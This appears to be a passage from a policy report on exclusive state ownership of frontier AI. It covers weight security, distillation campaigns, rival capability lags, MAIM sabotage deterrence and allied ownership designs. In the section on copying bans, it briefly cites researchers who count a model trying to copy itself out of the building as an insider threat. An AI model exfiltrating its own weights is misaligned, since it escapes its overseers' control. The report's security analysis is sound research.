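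Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. The draft therefore calls for chips that decrypt weights only internally, run only approved programs and encrypt the results before sending them on. That would protect the weights even if an intruder took over the rest of the computer. Current chips do part of this, but NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for some of the protection, and manufacturers generally do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a government that suddenly decided to take custody of a model could not get them quickly.

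The other weakness is people. The draft sorts staff into five grades. Those in the highest grades would be interviewed, have their references checked, accept intensive monitoring and work in pairs near the most sensitive equipment. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough, and think it may need government help or new legal powers. This favours some state involvement, but a government can vet a company's employees without owning the company.

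The ban would also have to cover copying by the AI itself, because Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the building as an insider threat.

State custody does not guarantee security either. RAND's examples of serious breaches include breaches at several American intelligence agencies, which had far more experience of keeping secrets than any AI company. Even a perfectly enforced ban on copying weights would leave the methods behind them exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation.

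### Copies that already exist

A government that trained its own model could follow these rules from the first day. If it took over a company's model instead, it would have to find the copies the company had already made, which might include backups, half-trained versions, compressed versions and files on rented servers. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, although this was becoming less common.

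The company's records would help, but they would not list secret copies. Even after confirming that every known copy is gone, inspectors could not prove that no others exist. The state might therefore do better to treat the seized model as already exposed and apply the strict rules to its successor, though the seized model's rivals and imitators would still exist.

### What is known about weight theft

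Few leaks of leading AI models are publicly known. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put the weights on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024, a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of one of its customers had leaked it.

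Both models leaked after the developer had let outsiders hold a copy. A rule that kept all copies in one owner's custody would probably have prevented both leaks, whether the owner was a state or a company. But we can learn little from these cases about theft by a foreign intelligence service, which would not publish what it took.

In April 2026 the office of Senator Banks (2026) released letters asking nine companies whether they could stop China from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government about threats. On 30 September Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, sent similar letters to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access the companies' weights, and for details of their defences.

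Khanna warned that a hostile group with stolen weights could endanger humanity, and that China could erase the American lead with a click. According to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, there are few known cases of malicious weight theft. AI companies have complained much more often about Chinese developers distilling their models.

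Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, made a stronger claim when he said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside Anthropic and OpenAI. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports the remark and his call for compulsory background checks, but gives no evidence that others could check. Coxon worked at both companies and may know things that he cannot publish. Even if he is right, the spies may not be able to steal a model, since most employees may have no way to copy the weights.

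Wiblin says, more cautiously, that it is "entirely possible" that China is stealing American weights, and so may have fuller access to the models than the US government has. He proposes a law that would make companies fix their security before they train anything more powerful. Such a law would not require public ownership, and he expects it could win votes from both parties.

The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because RAND's government contacts said that most of the major state attacks they know of never become public. But it isn't evidence that theft is already widespread, either. Answers to Khanna's questions would help if the companies can detect the attempts he asks about.

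### Is one holder safer than several?

Under simple assumptions, one well-guarded holder is much safer than five. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five holders has a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights to a thief in any year, and that the risks are independent. The chance that all five avoid theft for a year is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4 per cent. The chance of at least one theft is therefore 9.6 per cent, almost five times the risk with a single holder. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18 per cent with one holder and 64 per cent with five.

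However, the single holder's risk may not stay at 2 per cent. Hadshar and Davidson write in a research note for Forethought that a merged project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on each and probably better access to government expertise. It would also be a more attractive target, so foreign governments might attack it harder and start earlier, before its defences were complete. In the example, the single holder's advantage disappears if concentration raises its yearly risk to 9.6 per cent.

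Some security weaknesses, such as separate login systems, increase with the number of organizations, while others increase with the number of employees and buildings. If the single project became larger than the five smaller ones together, it could therefore have more ways for an intruder to get in than they did.

The assumption of independence also overstates the advantage of having a single holder. Five companies may use the same chips and much of the same software, so one hidden flaw could expose them all in the same week. If thefts from the five always happened together, the yearly chance of at least one would be 2 per cent, the same as for a single holder. The real figure is probably between 2 and 9.6 per cent.

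The risk of theft also depends on what the five holders have. If they are allies with identical copies of the best model, a thief needs to rob only the one with the weakest security, which is a good reason for the custody rule. A thief who robs one of five rival companies with different models may get only the second-best or fifth-best. The single project would put the best model and the combined knowledge of all five companies behind one set of defences.

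Governments can also reduce the risk without reducing the number of holders. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that the US government could provide strong security to several projects or require it by law, and that the companies would have a huge commercial incentive to comply. If better security cut each company's yearly risk from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, five independent companies together would be about as safe as the single holder in the example.

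Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merged project's weights would be harder to steal but that attackers would try harder to steal them. They cannot say which effect is larger. The answer probably depends on the attacker. Better defences would shut out many criminals, terrorists and smaller states, however badly they wanted the weights, but China has far greater resources, and a merger would give it a stronger reason to use them. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think a merger is more likely to keep weights from spreading widely than to keep them from China.

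## Could others soon have an equal system without copying it?

A ban on copying a model's weights does not stop a rival from training its own model. The rival can train on answers from the owner's model, which is called distillation, or rely on its own research and data.

### How answers become training data

In distillation, developers send a strong "teacher" model many questions and record its answers, along with its reasoning if they can see it. They discard the bad answers and train a "student" model to produce the good ones. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents on the practice, which The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one of the papers, from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers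 from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers can reuse the result of one expensive query many times.

The student model learns only what the answers contain. According to Reuters, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computers, but it can pass selected skills to a smaller model that costs less to run. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports test results for students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025.

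| Model | Weights used at each step | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Middle-sized student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to its teacher. The smallest scored little better on the science questions than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and that reasoning in many settings usually takes large-scale trial-and-error training, which the rival has to do itself. Its rough guess is that distillation makes up for some, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

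Distilling a model takes far less data than stealing its weights. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, which is roughly 16 gigabytes at four bytes a token. If outgoing data were limited to 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a trillion-weight model would take 105 days, but sending out that much text would take less than two. An owner who wants to prevent distillation therefore has to control who can query the model.

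### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, through millions of requests, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

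The agencies say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They say the companies also spread their requests over cloud services, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", so that no single American provider would see the whole pattern. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

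American companies had already made similar complaints. In February, according to Lawfare, Anthropic said that Chinese developers had conducted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes research on AI risk, reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million messages in three months to Alibaba alone.

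Some of the advisory's claims do not fit the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, one of which appeared in December 2025. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and was offline for about three weeks before Kimi K3 appeared in July, so Moonshot had at most a few weeks to collect the data. Either distillation works very quickly, or Fable 5 contributed only to the last stage of Kimi K3's training.

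China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation was baseless and that distillation is a neutral technique companies use worldwide, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It accused Washington of double standards, since American developers distil Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers over their training data. But the ministry's general defence of distillation does not address the specific charge that Chinese companies used disguised accounts to get around the providers' terms.

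Sources also disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a given distillation campaign transfers.

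### Closing the system to outsiders

A company that sells access to its model has trouble telling a distiller from an honest customer. The agencies advise companies to look for signs such as new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, and to subtly alter the model's answers when they suspect distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. An honest customer under suspicion would then unknowingly pay for worse answers. Stricter checks have had limited success so far. ASIS International reports that a committee of the US House of Representatives found that Chinese users still got in through proxies and resellers after American companies had tightened their controls. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April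 that companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

A state whose system had no outside users would avoid most of this difficulty. A foreign developer would have to recruit an official or break in, and would struggle to extract billions of tokens unnoticed from a closely monitored system. Five thousand answers, the number used in the Shanghai project, would be much easier to smuggle out, so the developer could still copy narrow skills.

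Closing the state's system would also stop hospitals, schools and businesses from using it, and would protect only that system. As long as companies kept selling access to models nearly as good, rivals could distil those instead.

### How far behind are the rivals?

Analysts usually express how far one group of developers is behind another as a lag in time. A lag of six months means the followers' best model scores about as well today as the leaders' best did six months ago. Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score.

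| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models on dozens of tests, late 2026 | 6.5 months |

The groups overlap, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Followers that lag by four months may also need more than four months to match today's leader. In Epoch AI's comparison, open-weight models were on average 8 points behind closed ones. Epoch AI also finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an open-weight model would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

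The gap looks smaller on other measures. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 calls it "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But that figure is a difference in scores, and even a small one can take months to make up.

The lag has also varied during 2026. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described it as proof that China could close the gap quickly, even if American companies pulled ahead again. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results. A few months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could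 grow to nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips and American companies had improved their defences against distillation. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one developer jumps ahead and the others work out how. In its comparison, open models have taken half as long to catch up with each new generation.

All these figures concern rivals that started from behind. The leading American companies are much closer to one another. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, all released between February and April 2026, scored 156.6, 156.1 and 156.2 on Epoch AI's index. The half-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is about two weeks of progress at the usual rate, and well within the margin of error. A government that had taken over only one of these companies that spring would have had no measurable lead over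 the other two.

### Chips, published research and staff

Epoch AI considers computing power the most important factor in who can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, combined. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors, also considers chips the most important factor. It attributes Chinese developers' progress to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation.

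80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at about 16 times China's. It reports that researchers would expect this difference alone to put Chinese models about 13 months behind, twice the lag that tests show. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap, the same effect as having four times as many chips. These numbers are consistent if every fourfold difference in computing power adds six and a half months to the lag, since 16 is four times four. But distillation would then explain the whole difference between the expected and measured lags, with no contribution from the skill of Chinese engineers, so the estimate for distillation is probably too high or the 13-month estimate too low. If the 13-month estimate is roughly right, a rival with no frontier model to distil might need about a year to match a secret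 state system.

Chinese developers buy some American chips legally, smuggle others and rent many more in data centres abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

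Published research shortens the lag further. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite having limited information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI suggests that just learning that something is possible encourages others to put effort into it. A state could keep its methods secret, but its rivals would still learn what is possible unless it also hid what the system can do. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* also reports, partly from industry rumour, that American data companies are selling training material to Chinese developers.

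People take methods with them when they change jobs. For now, this probably favours the leading American companies, where a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing number stay there to work. A state project's methods would also reach competitors if its staff left to work for them.

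Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas alone can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power, partly because the leaders borrow from the followers too. A secretive state project would have an advantage, since it could read everyone else's papers without publishing its own.

### What it would take to stop rivals from building

A government that owned one model and did nothing more would therefore have a lead of months, or perhaps a year if nobody could distil a comparable system. By comparison, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. To stay ahead longer, the government would have to keep improving its model about as fast as the frontier moves, or stop others from building their own.

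Limiting access to chips is the mildest way to stop others from building an equal system, and it has some effect when governments enforce the limits. Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips after Washington threatened to restrict shipments to the country, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models since the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips. But DeepSeek is moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, and export limits don't affect the American companies closest to the frontier.

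Licences would reach those companies. A law could forbid training runs above a certain amount of computation without permission, but the threshold would be hard to set. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released six months later, took about 5.8 × 10^24, or 86 times fewer, and scored slightly higher on the index. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and distillation may have helped Kimi K2.5. Still, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered Grok 4 but missed the higher-scoring Kimi K2.5. Officials would have to lower the threshold as methods improved, until it covered universities and ordinary businesses. They would also have to catch developers who split one large run into several small ones.

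A licensing authority could still approve careful private developers. For the state to be the only owner of such a system, the authority would have to refuse them all, which amounts to a ban on private frontier training. That goes much further than buying or seizing one company's model, because every other leading company would have to give up its main business. Foreign developers could also continue despite a national ban. Stopping them too would take a treaty or coercion, with the high risk of war that Barnett and Scher see in the national project.

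Whether supporters of the copying ban have to accept all this depends on why they support it. Someone who wants to keep a dangerous model from criminals benefits from every month of delay, and doesn't need the state to be the only developer. But someone who believes that only one such system should exist also has to defend a ban on rival development, because guarding the system's weights doesn't stop others from building their own.

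### Would a few months be enough?

People who favour a national project can reply that a short lead may be decisive if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose a state is six months ahead when its system becomes good enough to triple the speed of AI research. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the state has made another 18 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The rival's research then triples in speed too, so the gap stops growing, and the rival remains six months behind on the calendar. With a speed-up of 20 per cent, the gap would be only about seven months' worth of progress at the old pace, while with a tenfold speed-up it would be five years' worth. The gap would keep widening if the speed-up kept growing, or if the rival had too few chips to run as many AI researchers.

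The evidence for a large speed-up is thin so far. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay described the gains as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected this to change within a few years. The frontier has risen in a straight line on Epoch's index since September 2024, but this does not rule out a speed-up, because each point may take much more work near the top of the scale. If the leaders' own models were giving them a large advantage, the Chinese lag should have grown steadily, and it has not. If the lag does reach nine months, the tighter rules on chips and better defences against distillation would be simpler explanations. These measurements cover only models already tested, and later ones could be much better at research.

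The state would speed up its research most by having many copies of its best model work on it at once. A rule that kept all copies in state custody would allow this, but a strict cap on the number of running copies would slow the research that was supposed to make a short lead decisive.

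## What follows from shutting out foreign governments?

A foreign government with the same AI system could use it to break into the owner's computer networks, design new weapons, or watch and repress its own people. Supporters of exclusion want to prevent these uses. They also point out that each additional government with a copy gives spies another place to steal it from.

The second worry applies even to close allies, who would try to guard their copies but might fail. Haydn Belfield, who favours an allied project, admits in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people in this debate still worry about the example of Klaus Fuchs, the British citizen who was the most important Soviet spy at Los Alamos. But several Americans also spied for the Soviet Union, and the United States already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with a few allies. Belfield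 would keep the project's computers in the United States, guarded by American agencies. Allies could then send questions to the system without holding its weights. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to deny allies a copy, but a much weaker one to deny them all use.

### Why a rival might attack

A rival shut out of the system might try to destroy it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state trying to build superintelligence for itself alone invites sabotage. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

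Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole possession of superhuman AI scientists and engineers might quickly invent weapons that nobody else could match, and might even find a way to neutralize its rivals' nuclear missiles. Those rivals could not rely on a promise that it would never do so. Russia, they say, would take no comfort from American assurances of peaceful intent. Rivals would also have to fear that the project might lose control of the AI it built. They would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded.

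Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They describe increasingly serious measures, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. They hope that no state will try for a monopoly if it expects its rivals to escalate in this way.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but under MAIM a state threatens to act before its rival finishes building its AI system, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

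Some writers doubt the argument's starting point. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the argument as an example of the hype about military AI. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, because progress may stay gradual, rivals may steal the leader's model, and a nuclear power could probably protect enough of its missiles to strike back. A rival that shared these doubts would have much less reason to attack.

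To restrain the project by threatening sabotage, even a frightened rival would have to see what the project was doing and be able to damage it badly while keeping the conflict limited. Critics doubt that any of these conditions would hold.

### Could rivals see it coming?

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use enormous amounts of electricity and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to learn a great deal.

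Jason Ross Arnold replies in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting chips and buildings does not show how close a country is to superintelligence. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025 because it needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. The next surprise could come from a better algorithm, which satellites cannot photograph. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts, at many sites at once, while each government hides its work and perhaps spreads false information about it.

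A spy agency could miss a dangerous project, or it could mistake a harmless one, such as a new national cloud service, for a bid for domination. False alarms, any of which could start a war, may be common even if the agency is good at its job. Suppose it watches 20 large projects, one of which is dangerous. It recognizes a dangerous project nine times in ten and raises the alarm over a harmless one once in ten. On average it will produce 1.9 false alarms for every 0.9 true ones, so about two alarms in three will be mistaken.

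It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that training a model to write better software usually makes it better at AI research too. That research will probably be automated gradually, and no single step will look serious enough to justify an attack. Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

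Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure, and no enemy has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. But a cyberattack on infrastructure is a poor comparison, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, while a recursion inside a closed government laboratory might look like ordinary work until very late.

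### Could they stop it?

Abecassis thinks sabotage would delay a project but not end it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. An attack on the chips would probably miss many of them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither side halted the other's.

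A determined government might accept those odds. Suppose it values sole possession of superintelligence at $100 trillion and expects the project to cost $5 trillion. If rivals have a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project, its expected value is still $10 trillion, twice its cost. Rivals would need a better than 95 per cent chance of stopping the project to make it a bad investment. Otherwise they would have to threaten further punishment, such as attacks on ports or power stations, which makes a wider war more likely. This calculation leaves out caution, and Abecassis notes that many leaders would not stake $5 trillion and a possible war on a one-in-ten chance.

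Researchers at RAND raise a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme if it gives in to the threat, but also if it ignores the threat and is attacked, so it may as well continue and hope that no attack comes. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful without stopping every project. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which slows its research, and it may choose less alarming methods. If it refuses all inspections and fortifies its data centres, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

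### Could they keep the conflict limited?

Wildeford and Delaney consider escalation the biggest problem. In 2018 the first Trump administration said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders would have to weigh an uncertain danger of American domination against a real danger of nuclear war, and might decide to do nothing. If American officials expected this, the threat of sabotage would not restrain them.

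Governments could also make the opposite mistake. Arnold imagines each side deciding to attack first because it thinks the other is about to. The less time each government thinks it has, the more tempting this becomes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such dangers exist but blame them on the race for superintelligence, not on their proposal. They think agreed warnings, inspections and small first steps would give frightened governments something to do before launching missiles.

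A copying ban could make this problem worse. The security measures that keep spies away from the weights also protect the project from sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, by cyberattack or otherwise, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Theft can even reduce the danger of war. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM wrote that stealing a rival's weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is also much less violent than bombing a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

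A state should still try to stop rivals from stealing its model, since criminals might get it next. But a government that excluded every rival, hid its progress and locked away its model's weights would remove several of the things that might persuade a frightened neighbour to wait. The danger is small while the leading countries are only months apart and no AI system can decide a war. It would be greatest when one country seemed about to leave the others behind, which is the situation Aschenbrenner designed his national project for.

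### Restraint and talks

Some critics of MAIM would change what governments watch. Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Governments could monitor both more easily than judge a model's abilities, but drawing the line there would prevent or delay many useful applications of AI.

Others want to make the threat less necessary. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) seeks stability through resilience, drawing on the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. A country that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds mutual restraint and assurances. A government can begin to build resilience alone, while restraint requires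 some trust that the other side is holding back too.

The United States and China have made modest progress in talks on AI. They held their first formal meeting on the subject in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026, the U.S. government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest.

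An incident channel would help most with false alarms. If American analysts saw a sudden burst of activity in Chinese data centres, officials could ask about it before anyone considered an attack. But the channel wouldn't by itself let them check the answer, and a government with a secret project would have a strong reason to lie.

### What exclusion would mean for allies

For allies, the main danger is dependence. When Anthropic switched off its models after the US order of June 2026, customers in allied countries lost access for about three weeks. Under sole state ownership, allies would be shut out from the start, and permanently.

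An ally that wants to avoid such interruptions could download an open model, though the model would usually be somewhat weaker. It could also build its own, but most allies cannot afford to do this alone.

Together the allies have more to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Other important suppliers are in South Korea and Japan. Belfield suggests that if Washington shut these countries out, they could combine their chip industries with British and Canadian researchers and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could have been the start of such a project.

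Belfield considers this very much the allies' second choice. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan might not dare to withhold chips from the United States, because they depend on it for defence against China. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists more drastic threats that countries could make, such as supplying China instead or forbidding their citizens to work on American AI. It concedes that these seem far-fetched today, but argues that countries would behave very differently if they believed AGI was near and that they might soon lose all power over their own affairs.

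Exclusion would also deprive the owner of allies' help. Belfield estimates that, if past trends continue, a single leading training run will cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the data centre for it about ten times as much. Allies could pay part of this. They could also provide skilled staff, many of whom might hesitate to help build a system that would leave their own countries powerless. After Congress cut Britain off from American atomic work in 1946, the British spent six years building their own bomb, and the United States gained little from that work.

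### Designs for shared ownership

*AGI and World Government*, another Forethought note, argues that after a large enough jump in AI abilities, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. If the project were more powerful than everyone else combined, nobody could refuse its demands. Foreign governments excluded from it would then have no say in decisions that bound them. This is the best reason for sharing ownership, though it depends on a much greater advantage than anyone has today.

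The Baruch Plan was an early design for sharing such a technology. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous part of atomic energy, from uranium mines to plants making material for bombs. The authority would also license harmless uses and inspect every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. Baruch drew on an earlier American report, which recommended spreading the authority's plants among several countries so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have theirs.

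The United States offered to give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

The disagreement over timing would be even harder to settle for AI. Inspectors could have watched the Americans dismantle a bomb, but a state that handed over its model's weights could secretly keep a copy. An international authority for AI would therefore also have to control the large data centres to prevent the former owner from running its copy.

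Belfield models his partnership of allied governments and companies on the F-35 fighter programme. Washington led that programme, and other countries' rights depended on how much they paid. It was also notorious for delays and rising costs. In his AI project, the US government would probably make the decisions after informing and consulting the others, who could complain or withdraw. Belfield thinks even this limited influence would make a surprise attack less likely, because an American president could hardly persuade so many partners to join one in secret.

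He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities.

| Quality | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Allied | National | Private |
| Security against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safety | Allied | National | Private |
| Avoiding a race | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk of war | Allied | Private | National |
| Low risk of misuse by the owner | Allied | Private | National |
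| Feasibility | Private | National | Allied |

The ranks are Belfield's own judgements. If a first place scores one point, a second two and a third three, the allied project has the best (lowest) total, 10, and the other two have 16 each. The national project overtakes the allied one only if security counts more than seven times as much as each of the other qualities. But ranks do not show how large the differences are. If stolen model weights could cause a catastrophe, a small advantage in security might matter more than a large one in legitimacy. The chance that a project gets started also matters, because one that never starts has none of these qualities.

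Forethought's design gives other countries firmer rights. It is modeled on Intelsat, an organization that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found the new organization, and other countries, including China, could join later. The organization would own the models and hire one or more companies to develop them. Members would need its permission to train a model with more than 10^27 operations.

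The United States would have 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Ten per cent would go to all countries in good standing, and the rest would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but would not get votes. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

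If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed to settle a major question. The United States would therefore need outside votes if almost any of its eight partners objected. The other shareholders combined could never outvote the United States, because they would have only 48 per cent.

The founders would each keep part of the encrypted weights. Forethought suggests protecting the encryption key with a method called Shamir's secret sharing. For example, to require any six of nine founders to cooperate, engineers would hide the key in a random polynomial of degree five and give each founder one point on its curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key, but five reveal nothing about it. Each founder would also have access to a switch that could shut down the data centres, although Forethought admits that the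 US government might refuse this.

Countries outside the project would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to some models, as long as they did not train large models without permission or attack any member. A rival that sabotaged the project would therefore risk losing these benefits. Forethought is unsure about its plan, however. It worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power, and has become more hesitant since first drafting the plan, partly because it now thinks AI may speed up AI research less dramatically than it had expected.

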